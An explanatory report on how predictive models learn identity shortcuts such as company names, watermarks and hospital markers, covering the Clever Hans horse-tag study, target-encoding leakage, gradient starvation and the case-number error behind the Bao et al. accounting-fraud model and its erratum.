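# When predictive models learn who instead of what: company names and other identity features as shortcuts

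## What an identity shortcut is

A predictive model uses recorded information about a case to estimate something unknown about it. A bank may use one to predict which companies will default on a loan, and a hospital may use one to read chest X-rays. The record usually also reveals which organisation the case involves, for example through the borrower's name or a mark that one hospital's equipment leaves on its images. A model can then score well by recognising the organisation and predicting the usual outcome for it, while making little use of the facts of the case. This is an identity shortcut if the model's score falls sharply on data that wasn't used to build or test it.

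### The horse and the copyright tag

The standard illustration comes from image recognition. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, where the task is to identify which of twenty kinds of object a picture contains. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image and applies a simple linear rule to the summary. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The two scored nearly the same on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest) of 80.45% for the older model and 81.60% for the network. On sheep the gap was 25 points. The older model averaged only 59.99% over all twenty classes,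 so horses looked like one of its strengths.

To find out what those scores were based on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output for one picture and works backwards through the computation, dividing the score at each step among that step's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In the method's basic form, the total stays the same at every step, so the shares of all the pixels sum to the output, Σ R_p = f(x), where f(x) is the model's output for picture x and R_p is the share of pixel p. Colouring every pixel by its share gives a heat map.

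The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a small source tag, or copyright watermark, in the lower left corner. Roughly a fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark along the bottom edge, and it was distinctive of horses. Researchers had used the collection for most of a decade without noticing. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a walkthrough of the same classifier for users of the heat-map viewer ViRelAy, identifies several clusters of horse pictures, each with a different copyright notice.

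Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These chosen examples alone don't show how often the classifier relied on the tag. The average heat map for the whole class is better evidence of that, because the same corner stands out in it. Bach, Montavon and colleagues had reported the tag four years earlier in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), and had computed such averages over samples of 47 to 177 pictures.

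The tag cannot account for the entire score, since four in five horse pictures lacked it. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heat maps into clusters and found four cues that led the classifier to label a picture "horse". Only one of them, a horse with a rider, has much to do with the animal. The others were hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

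The researchers suggest that the network did not rely on the mark because it had already seen many animals in ImageNet and could use what it had learned about their appearance, whereas the older model had only a small and rather uniform collection to learn from. The older model also computed separate summaries for separate regions of the picture, which made a mark in a fixed corner easy to pick out. The researchers did not test this explanation separately. The same analysis showed that the network used a different shortcut for some aeroplanes. It recognised them by the strip of padding that software had added at the edge of the picture to make it square, because around aeroplanes that strip is mostly plain blue.

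Later work found the same weakness in other models and data. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a neural network learned to tell unusual pictures from ordinary ones, with the PASCAL horses as the unusual class, and its heat maps were hottest on the watermark. In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024), a classifier trained to tell mares from zebras came to depend on a planted watermark that was rarer than the original tag, appearing in only 10% of the mare pictures, or 5% of the whole set. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where part of the original team worked, reports similar artefacts in ImageNet and in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin images.

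The "Clever Hans" in the 2019 title was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans was reading his questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them, much as the classifier failed without its tag. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats Clever Hans behaviour and shortcuts as the same thing.

### From test scores to shortcuts

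In the bank example, each past loan is one record. Its *features* are the information the model receives about it, such as the borrower's revenue, debt and industry. Its *label* is the outcome the model must predict, either default or repayment. The bank divides its records into a training set and a test set. It trains the model on the features and labels of the training set, adjusting the model until its predictions fit the labels. It then gives the model only the features of the test set and compares the predictions with the labels it held back.

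The resulting score is useful only if the test records resemble the loans the model will be used on. Most developers divide their records by a *random split*, which makes the test set resemble the training set (statisticians say that both come from the same distribution) but doesn't make either resemble next year's loans. A quirk of the collection appears in both sets, as the horse tags did, so a model that relies on it gets a higher test score.

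*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those in the real world. In the paper's toy example, a network sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data perfectly: sorting by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. A simple network learned position. It did very well on test pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke the link between shape and position. People intend the network to sort by shape, but nothing in the training data marks shape as the right rule.

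A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to a task. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly concede that inferring a horse from the tag is perfectly valid within that collection. The rule would keep working if every future picture came from the same suppliers with the same tags. It fails because the task was to recognise horses in photographs generally.

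In this report, an *entity* is the organisation, person or source that a record belongs to. An *identity feature* is any input that a model can use to identify that entity. It can be direct, such as a name or customer number, or indirect, such as a tag in the corner of a photograph that indicates who supplied the picture. An *identity shortcut* is a shortcut that relies on an identity feature.

A *proxy* is a feature used in place of a fact that nobody measured. For example, lenders cannot observe how careful a company's managers are, so the company's name may serve as a proxy for their care. A proxy can be reliable or unreliable, and some stay reliable for decades. A rule built on a proxy becomes a shortcut when the link between the proxy and the missing fact fails under the conditions where the rule needs to work.

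### Four reasons why a name predicts

Two companies with the same accounts, customers and managers would be equally likely to repay, whatever they were called. Yet a company's name may predict default very well, and this can happen in at least four ways.

Records of the same case may appear in both the training and test data. Suppose the bank holds twelve quarterly records of a haulage company that later defaulted, all labelled "default". A random split puts perhaps nine of them in the training set and three in the test set. A model that has only learned to associate the company's name with default will classify all three correctly, but that association won't help it predict whether another haulage company will default.

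People may also collect data in a way that makes sources and labels coincide. Suppose a team building a fraud detector takes its fraudulent invoices from one retailer's closed investigations and its honest invoices from a few other companies. Every invoice in the data with the retailer's name on it is then fraudulent, purely because of where the team looked. The horse tag is another example, and so, largely, is a medical case that Geirhos and colleagues describe. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost without error, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict reasonably well without learning much about the disease.

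A language model may also have learned the entity's later history from its training text. For example, an analyst might test whether a model can spot a failing company by giving it the 2019 annual report of a retailer that went bankrupt in 2021. If the model's training text runs to 2023, the retailer's name may be enough for it to predict the bankruptcy, using information that no reader of the report could have had in 2019.

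Finally, the entity may have a lasting trait that the other features don't capture. Two building firms report the same revenue and debt, but the owner of one has paid his creditors late for twenty years. The bank's data has no column for this, so the firm's name acts as a proxy for it, and a lender would be wrong to ignore the name if the owner is still in charge next year.

On a random split, the name raises the score in all four cases. In three of them the higher score is misleading, because it depends on something the model will not have when it is used. The haulier's name does not help with a company outside the data, the retailer's name stops indicating fraud once legitimate invoices from the same retailer arrive, and a remembered bankruptcy does not help forecast events that nobody has written about yet. The late payer's habit is different because it exists outside the data set. How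 much weight it deserves depends on how long the firm's record is and how stable the habit has been.

The four are rarely separate in real data. The haulier may have defaulted because of a chronic weakness that would also affect its next loan. The hospitals may really have differed in how many pneumonia patients they treated, in which case a hospital's identity was informative for its own future patients but misleading for those of other hospitals. So one has to ask not only whether a model uses names, but also which of these links it is using and for which future cases.

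### Leakage and overfitting

*Leakage* is an older, related term for building a model with information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. If the bank's table of past loans includes the date on which an insolvency administrator took office, the model will predict default very well on those loans, but the date will be missing for every new applicant. A company's name is normally not leakage, because the bank knows it on the day of the application. The fraud detector above therefore has an identity shortcut without leakage in this sense. The name on the invoice is a legitimate input and is available on time, but the way the team collected its data created a false pattern between the name and fraud.

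The two problems overlap when the name gives the model information it should not have. The haulier's name links its outcome in the training records to its test records, and in the remembered bankruptcy, the name lets the model recall an event that happened after the prediction date. In both cases every column in the table may be legitimate, so searching for suspicious columns, a natural first check for leakage, may find nothing.

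A model *overfits*, in the ordinary sense, when it fits accidents of its training records that do not recur even in test records from the same distribution. It then scores well on the training data and poorly on the test data. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the horse classifier had "overfitted" its data set, and they are right to put the word in quotation marks. The tag was not an overfitting feature under the definitions of Geirhos and colleagues, because it also worked on the test pictures, so the problem did not show in the test score.

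Names can produce either failure, depending on how consistent an entity's labels are. Suppose a company has one loan in the training set, which defaulted because of a warehouse fire, and three in the test set, all repaid. A model that memorises the name will get those three wrong, and the errors will lower its test score on the random split. If all four loans had defaulted, the same model would have predicted all three test loans correctly.

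## How training turns a name into a predictor

A model calculates with numbers, so a company's name can affect a prediction only after software has turned it into numbers. There are four common ways to do this.

The simplest way to give a model company names is to add a column for every company to the table of past loans, which practitioners call one-hot encoding. A haulier's column holds 1 in that haulier's records and 0 everywhere else. Training gives each column a weight, which rises if the company's records mostly ended in default and falls if they mostly ended in repayment. A bank with 50,000 borrowers gets 50,000 extra columns, filled almost entirely with zeros. *Quantile Encoder* (2021) lists this growth as a drawback of the method, and adds that it cannot handle a category that first appears after training. A new company has no column, so its name adds nothing to the prediction.

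*Target encoding* replaces the name with one number, the company's average past outcome ("target" is another word for label). A company with three defaults in four records gets 0.75. This saves a lot of space, but it also gives the model the company's track record directly.

A neural network can learn a vector for each company. The vector is a short list of numbers that starts random, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the network. Companies with similar outcomes tend to end up with similar vectors, because that reduces the training error.

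A language model looks up a learned vector for every word or word fragment in a document, including the company's name. An analyst who gives it annual reports therefore includes the companies' names without deciding to. Baly and colleagues studied another example, news articles that mention their own outlet.

### How target encoding leaks the label

Target encoding has a technical fault that can make a name look far more useful than it is. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, the paper behind a widely used program for making predictions from tables, start from the usual formula. In the bank's terms it is

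encoded value = (company's defaults + a·p) / (company's records + a),

where p is the default rate over all companies and a sets how strongly the formula pulls companies with few records towards that rate. The fault is that the company's defaults include the very record that the model is learning to predict.

Suppose every company has a single record, half the companies defaulted, and a = 1. A company that defaulted gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and a company that repaid gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The rule "predict default above 0.5" classifies the training records perfectly, although the names contain no information. Every new company gets 0.5, so the model makes the same prediction for all of them and is right half the time.

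Leaving each record out of its own average also fails. Suppose a company has ten records, five of them defaults. The other nine contain four defaults if the omitted record defaulted and five if it was repaid, so the encoded values are 4/9 and 5/9. A model can learn just as easily that the lower value marks a default. Prokhorenkova and colleagues instead put the training records in random order and encode each one using only the records before it. They use several random orders because records near the start of any one order have very few records before them.

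*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a more serious version of the fault, in which the averages also included the labels of the test records. This raised the AUC by an average of 0.021 across 1,208 data sets with categorical features. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Replacing categories with arbitrary integers, which uses no labels, had almost no effect. The leak can also change which features a model relies on. In *Sampling Techniques in Bayesian Target Encoding* (2020), two categorical features had lower importance in a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) when the encoding used random draws instead of plain averages.

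A careful encoding removes only this leak. If a company defaulted in 90% of its past records, its encoded value will still be close to 0.9, and the model can still use that value to recognise the company.

### Two companies, worked through

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of records from two companies. Company A defaulted in 90% of its records and company B in 10%, so half of all records are defaults. The bank also has one content feature, a yes-or-no assessment of the accounts, which is right 70% of the time. The assessment and the name are independent given the outcome, so the assessment is equally reliable for both companies.

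The *log-odds* of default are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Independent pieces of evidence can be combined by adding their contributions to the log-odds. The name adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for A and subtracts the same amount for B. The content adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 if it points to default and subtracts 0.85 if it points to repayment.

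If company A has worrying accounts, the total is 2.20 + 0.85 = 3.05 and the probability of default is 95%. If its accounts are reassuring, the total is 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 and the probability is still 79%. The accounts never reverse the prediction, so the model predicts default for every record of A and repayment for every record of B, and it is right 90% of the time.

A new company's name doesn't help the model predict. If the model has learned the content weight, and the assessment works as well for new companies as for old ones, the model is right 70% of the time. Without that weight, it can only guess. If A and B swap behaviour, perhaps because A gets new managers and B loses its main customer, the name predicts the wrong outcome in 90% of records and accuracy falls to 10%.

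| | Name only | Name and content |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known companies | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on new companies | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy if A and B exchange behaviour | 10% | 10% |
| Average log loss on known companies | 0.325 | 0.295 |

A random split tests both models on known companies, where their accuracy is identical. The models differ only in log loss, a penalty of −ln(q) for each record, where q is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. A developer who compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer the model that also works for new companies.

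### Why the content weight may never be learned

Most models learn by *gradient descent*. The training program calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss, moves all the weights a little in that direction, and repeats. In the model above, each record affects this calculation in proportion to its error, which is the probability the model still gives to the wrong outcome.

The weights start at zero, so every prediction is 50% and the average error is 0.5. With both features coded as +1 or −1, the pull on the name weight is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 and the pull on the content weight is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, so the name weight grows twice as fast at first. By the time the name weight reaches 2.20, the average error has fallen to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the content weight were still zero, the pull on it would be 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072. With a name that was right 99% of the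 time, that pull would be about 0.008.

In this simple model, a small pull on the content weight is enough, because any positive content weight gives 70% accuracy on new companies. A lasso penalty, which many developers use to discourage needless weights, can change that. It adds a fixed amount to the loss per unit of weight, so a weight stays at zero unless the pull on it exceeds that amount. At a penalty of 0.15, the content weight would survive if content were the only feature, since the pull on it starts at 0.2. With the name in the model, the name weight settles at 1.10, the average error is 0.30 and the pull on the content weight is only 0.12. This is less than the penalty, so the content weight stays at zero and the model can only guess about new companies.

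Neural networks can fail to learn content even without such a penalty, because they have to build the content feature from words or pixels. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more generally, so that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network trained on the log loss (cross-entropy), with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked.

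Their experiment on Colored MNIST is close to the two-company example. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. They also made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that used shape alone could score at most 75%. A network with ordinary training scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. The same network trained on greyscale pictures scored 73.0% on the test data, so it could learn the shapes.

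The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. It stops the network from becoming very confident from colour alone, which leaves some error that learning the shapes can reduce. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still used colour, and on coloured pictures with no digit it did as badly as the ordinary network, at 9.4% accuracy. But it had also learned the shapes, which outweighed the colour when both were present. The researchers chose their training settings using the test data, as was usual for this task, so 68.4% is a measure of what the network could have learned rather than what a developer without such data would get.

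LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small network trained on labels that depend on two inputs jointly, so neither input is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most records. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If the exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network then fails to learn the true rule, even with data that would have been sufficient without the shortcut. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, the true rule stayed suppressed.

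When exceptions were more frequent, the network did learn the true rule, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze this case only in simplified form, for a single neuron. In their analysis, the shortcut's log-odds settle at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions, so a shortcut that is right 90% of the time settles at ln(9), like the name in the two-company example. The true rule then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. A shortcut that is right 99% of the time therefore delays the true rule more than four times as long as one that is right 90% of the time.

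The training method also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, another standard method, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On artificial data with a simple shortcut and a complex true rule, Adam learned more of the true rule. Pezeshki and colleagues had found that switching to Adam made no difference in their own toy problem, so it doesn't always help. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large training steps also reduce reliance on the shortcut. In its Colored MNIST runs, a large update occasionally undid the growth of the shortcut, presumably after the network had got some exceptions wrong. Both results fit the account above, in which records that contradict the name keep the content weight growing.

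Both outcomes also occur in current large models. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a model that answers questions about videos. Further training taught it to guess many answers from the wording of the question. On SSv2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, the video still helped it more than before that training. On another benchmark, Perception Test, its accuracy with the video only matched the original model's, while its accuracy from the text alone rose by 17.0 points, so the shortcut had replaced part of what the model used to get from the video.

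### Predictive features and easily extracted features

In the two-company example the name is the better predictor, so any sensible method would give it more weight for known companies. But a network may favour a name even when it is the weaker predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

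The researchers tested the difference on artificial data. Each of 3,200 training records had two hidden features, which they mixed into 100 input numbers. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but the researchers could amplify it in the input. They measured shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to +1, as how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier for the same data did. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature, networks relied on it too much, and the bias grew with depth. Linear models showed relatively little bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it.

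The researchers found a similar pattern in photographs of birds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour raised accuracy again.

Company names should be highly available by this standard, although this is an inference from Hermann and colleagues' results, since they did not test names. A target-encoded average is a single input that needs no further processing. In an annual report, the name recurs in the same spelling on page after page, and Hermann and colleagues count repetition as one source of availability. But signs of financial trouble are scattered through notes and tables and worded differently in every report.

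Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, adapted the measures of predictivity and availability to real pictures. In two standard collections, one of birds and one of celebrity faces, shortcuts had lower predictivity and higher availability than the true labels. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the researchers identified each shortcut from the trained network's predictions. Their theoretical results are more informative. Hermann and colleagues had proved that linear networks are unbiased if records in the same group barely differ. Lim and colleagues allowed for more variation within groups and found that linear networks then favour the feature shared by the largest groups. They also showed that the shortcut can still dominate under a strong version of the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed. Using a simple model or an output penalty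 therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor will avoid relying on a company's name when the name fits the outcome in most of the data.

### Why almost any word correlates with the label

The examples so far have assumed that some names correlate with certain outcomes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that such correlations are nearly unavoidable in collected text. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, each would have a 50% probability given any one word. They consider understanding language such a task, because "amazing" can appear in a scathing review and a competent reader would not judge by that word alone.

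In their deliberately simple model of data collection, a person draws cases from an unbiased supply. Whenever a certain word occurs with a certain label, the person discards the case with probability r and draws again. A remaining case that contains the word then has the other label with probability 1/(2 − r). If a company defaulted on half its loans and a bank's archive lost one in ten of the repaid ones this way, the company would appear to have defaulted on 52.6% of its loans.

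Larger collections of records contain more detectable correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues test each word with z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of the label among the word's n occurrences and p₀ is the share expected without bias. With thousands of words to test, z has to be about 5 to rule out chance. If there are two labels and p₀ = 0.5, a word that occurs 100 times needs a share of 75% to reach that threshold, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%.

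The researchers applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They found that a very large number of the roughly 28,000 words correlated with a label, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "there".

They then checked whether a language model trained on SNLI had learned these correlations. For each label, they took the 50 words most strongly correlated with it and the 50 most weakly correlated, and gave the model each word on its own. The predicted probability of the label was higher for the strongly correlated words than for the weakly correlated ones, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. Single words are unnatural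 inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, so these results show that the model had learned the correlations but not how much they affect its predictions on full sentences.

The definition is too strict for company names in one respect, because a name can carry real information about a lasting trait. Gardner and colleagues grant that "amazing" is a useful clue for anyone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. But their argument means that a correlation between a name and a label is weak evidence of such a trait, because the way people collected the records could easily have produced the correlation.

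### More records or more companies

Collecting more records from A and B doesn't help. The bank's estimate of company A's 90% default rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 records and 0.3 with 10,000. The name weight stays at 2.20, and the bank only becomes more certain of it. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about their biased collector, where the probability 1/(2 − r) doesn't depend on the number of records, so a larger sample from the same process only gives a more precise estimate of the bias.

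Adding companies can help, because accidental differences between companies become less likely to match the split between those that mostly default and those that mostly repay. With only two companies, anything that distinguishes A from B works as well as the name, such as the auditor, the city or the typeface of the accounts. A trait that each company has or lacks at random, with equal chances, will separate one mostly defaulting company from one mostly repaying company half the time. It will perfectly separate five of each only once in 512 times. An assessment that reflects a company's finances should remain about 70% reliable however many companies the bank adds.

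Gardner and colleagues make a similar argument, which they describe as intuition rather than proof, about the people who write examples for language data sets. Hiring more writers dilutes each one's habits if those habits are unrelated, but does not dilute habits they share. Companies can share misleading traits too. If the data on all the defaulting companies comes from one insolvency administrator's files, the format of those files will predict default however many companies they cover.

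Company names also remain useful on a random split when more companies are added. Suppose half of a thousand companies default in 90% of their records and the other half in 10%, and the training set has just one record from each. A model that gives every other record the same label as its company's training record will be right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, well above the 70% accuracy from content. Only a test on companies absent from the training data (an entity-held-out split) would show whether the model had also learned to use the content.

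## How models recognise an organisation without its name

If the bank deletes the name column from its table of loans, each row still shows the borrower's revenue, debt and number of employees. An analyst who knows the industry could identify many of the companies from these figures. A model can also use them to match rows from the same company, without any names. Two rows with nearly identical figures probably describe the same company in different years, so a model trained on the first row, where the loan ended in default, can score well by predicting default for the second.

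A feature helps identify an entity if it stays roughly constant for that entity and differs between entities. Total assets usually meet both conditions. A retailer with $4.1 billion of assets one year may have $4.3 billion the next, while most other companies are far smaller or larger. Annual profit is a less reliable clue because it can double or turn into a loss within a year. House style can identify the outlet that published a news article, and scanner settings can identify the hospital that produced an image. Language models can sometimes identify the company in a news item with its name masked.

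A combination of features can identify a company even when no single feature does. If there are 6,000 listed companies, and each figure in the accounts shows only which of ten equally common size bands a company falls into, one figure narrows the search to about 600 companies. Four unrelated figures give 10,000 possible combinations, and about 55% of the companies would have a unique one. A fifth figure raises that share to 94%. Real figures are related, since a company with large sales usually has large debts and inventories too, so more of them are needed to identify a company. But a model normally receives exact amounts, which narrow the search more than bands do, and it may receive dozens of them.

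### Fraud detection from raw accounts

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, built a model of this kind. Each record was one company's accounts for one year, labelled by whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, had issued an enforcement release about them. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, counts 146,045 company-years from 1991 to 2014 in the published data. Of these, 964 (0.7%) are fraudulent, and they belong to 413 enforcement cases.

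The model's inputs were 28 raw figures, such as total assets, inventories and the share price. The researchers explain in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that they used only readily available financial data so that the model would work cheaply for any listed company. The file also contained a company identifier, but the model did not receive it.

Earlier fraud models mostly used ratios, which hide a company's size. A small bakery chain and an oil company can both have debt equal to 40% of their assets. Raw amounts reveal size, which is much of what distinguishes one company from another.

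The learning method, RUSBoost, could make use of that. It builds a long series of decision trees, which sort records by thresholds, and each new tree concentrates on the records that earlier trees got wrong. Before building each tree, it randomly discards most of the non-fraud records so that they don't vastly outnumber the frauds. A few thresholds can isolate a single company, for example by selecting assets between $4.0 and $4.5 billion and narrow ranges of inventories and shares outstanding. The benchmark was a seven-variable logistic regression that Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. A logistic regression gives each input one weight, so it cannot raise the score for companies within a few narrow ranges without also raising it for many companies outside them.

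Bao and colleagues tested the model on each year from 2003 to 2008. They trained it on data that ended two years earlier, so the model for 2003 learned from 1991 to 2001. The gap allowed time for frauds to come to light. Splitting by time is more realistic than splitting at random, but neither prevents the model from recognising companies, because any company that stayed in business can appear in both the training and test data.

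### One fraud on both sides of the split

Half of the frauds in the data lasted at least two years, and some lasted four or more. If a company falsified its accounts from 2000 to 2003, its 2000 and 2001 accounts would be in the training data and its 2003 accounts in the test data, much as the haulier's quarterly records fell on both sides of a random split.

Bao and colleagues called this risk *serial fraud* and warned that their method might be "better able to fit a fraudulent firm than a fraudulent firm-year". To prevent this, they decided to relabel the training years of any fraud that also appeared in the test year as honest. Their program listed the case numbers of the frauds in the test year, searched the training data for the same numbers and set those labels to zero.

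Walker noticed that the data had two columns of case numbers. One held the SEC's own numbers, and the other, which the program used, added a 1 or a 2 to the end of each. Seventeen of the 413 cases had both endings because a year in the middle of the fraud had dropped out of the data when one of the 28 figures was missing. The years before the gap received a 1 and the years after it a 2.

For example, the SEC's case 2504 covers the accounts of Delphi, a car-parts maker, from 2000 to 2004. Because of a gap in the middle, Delphi's earlier years became case 25041 and its later years 25042. When the program searched the training data for 25042, it found nothing, so Delphi's earlier years kept their fraud label. Walker concludes that without the new numbers, the model would not have identified Delphi in 2003 or 2004.

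Ten of the model's 16 correct detections came from the 17 cases. When Walker put the SEC's numbers back and reran the program, he counted nine detections, down from 15 on the unchanged data. He could not explain why he got 15 instead of the published 16. The share of flagged company-years that were fraudulent fell from 4.2% to 2.5%, slightly below the benchmark's 2.63%.

In *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, Gow (2022) later reproduced the renumbering in about 14 lines of code. His list of affected cases matches Walker's except for one company, which was the subject of two overlapping SEC cases.

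### The reply and the erratum

In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), Bao, Ke and colleagues wrote that they found no evidence that the issue changed their conclusions. According to Walker's *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021), they objected that he had not adjusted the number of trees after changing the labels. With that adjustment, they found ten frauds instead of his nine. They also argued that the SEC's case number alone could be the wrong guide, because if the early years of a fraud had come to light before the test year, an analyst at the time could have known about them and used them for training.

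That argument could justify an exception for frauds with a known date of discovery, but the renumbering created exceptions wherever the database lacked a figure. Gow points out that a missing figure does not show that a fraud has become public. He adds that the label represents an SEC release. In his data, the SEC never published a release before the end of the last year that the release covered, so an analyst working while a fraud was under way would always have seen a zero.

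In a 2022 erratum, the researchers acknowledged that their published results were too high. According to their explanation, quoted in Klein's *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (2023), they had intended to relabel every fraud that spanned the training and test periods, but about 10% of these cases kept their fraud label in the training data, which helped the model. They attributed the error to their program. Walker's *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* (2022) attributes it to the case numbers in the data set, and Gow agrees that the published program did not cause it.

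The researchers used two measures of how well each model ranked the company-years. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. *NDCG@k*, which they considered more useful to regulators, covers only the top k records, here the top 1% of each year, or about 60 company-years. A fraud at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest total any ranking could have reached, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If a year has two frauds and the model ranks them 3rd and 7th, its total is 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 points. A perfect ranking would total 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 0.51.

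The table shows the 2003–2008 results from the original paper and the erratum, as reported by Gow. The benchmark's AUC in both columns and its original NDCG@k are calculated from the percentage differences he quotes.

| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@k, RUSBoost | 0.049 | 0.0237 |
| NDCG@k, older benchmark | 0.028 | 0.0273 |
| Frauds in the top 1%, RUSBoost | 16 | 10 |
| Frauds in the top 1%, older benchmark | 9 | 8 |
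| AUC, RUSBoost | 0.725 | 0.7228 |
| AUC, older benchmark | 0.672 | 0.671 |

After the correction, RUSBoost's NDCG@k fell from 75% above the benchmark to 13% below it. RUSBoost still found two more frauds than the benchmark, which is possible because NDCG@k also depends on how high each fraud ranks. With so few detections, the corrected figures do not show that either model is better at finding frauds near the top of the ranking. The erratum emphasises 2003–2005, when RUSBoost remained ahead on NDCG@k. Gow objects that the original paper had chosen 2003–2008 as its main test period.

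The AUC hardly changed because it depends on the whole ranking. Suppose a year has 6,000 records, 40 of them fraudulent, and one fraud drops from rank 50 to rank 500. That fraud no longer adds anything to NDCG@k, but the AUC falls by only about 0.002. A model that recognises a few known offenders can therefore have a much higher NDCG@k with almost no change in AUC.

The textbook chapter *Prediction* uses the same fraud data and avoids the relabelling problem by counting a training year as fraudulent only if the SEC had already published its release on the fraud. The two-year gap has another weakness, because an analyst at the end of September 2002 could not yet have seen the releases for 90% of the fraudulent company-years from 2000, or 83% of those from 1999.

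The chapter also shows how the problem can affect the choice of features. Andrew Fastow was Enron's finance chief during its fraud. If a developer trains a model on Enron's 1998 and 1999 accounts and checks it on its 2000 accounts, a feature for the initials "AF" will appear to predict fraud. The chapter's method prevents this by keeping all of a company's years together when dividing the data for tuning, which is a form of entity-held-out split.

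### Companies that resemble known offenders

Correcting the case numbers does not stop a model from comparing companies by size. *Machine Learning and Accounting Fraud Prediction*, a study from Ruhr University Bochum, examined how recent algorithms classify companies using SEC enforcement data. It found that they mainly flag companies whose absolute figures are close to those of known fraud companies in the training data. They don't use unusual combinations of figures typical of certain frauds, such as sales growing much faster than incoming cash, although in theory they should detect them.

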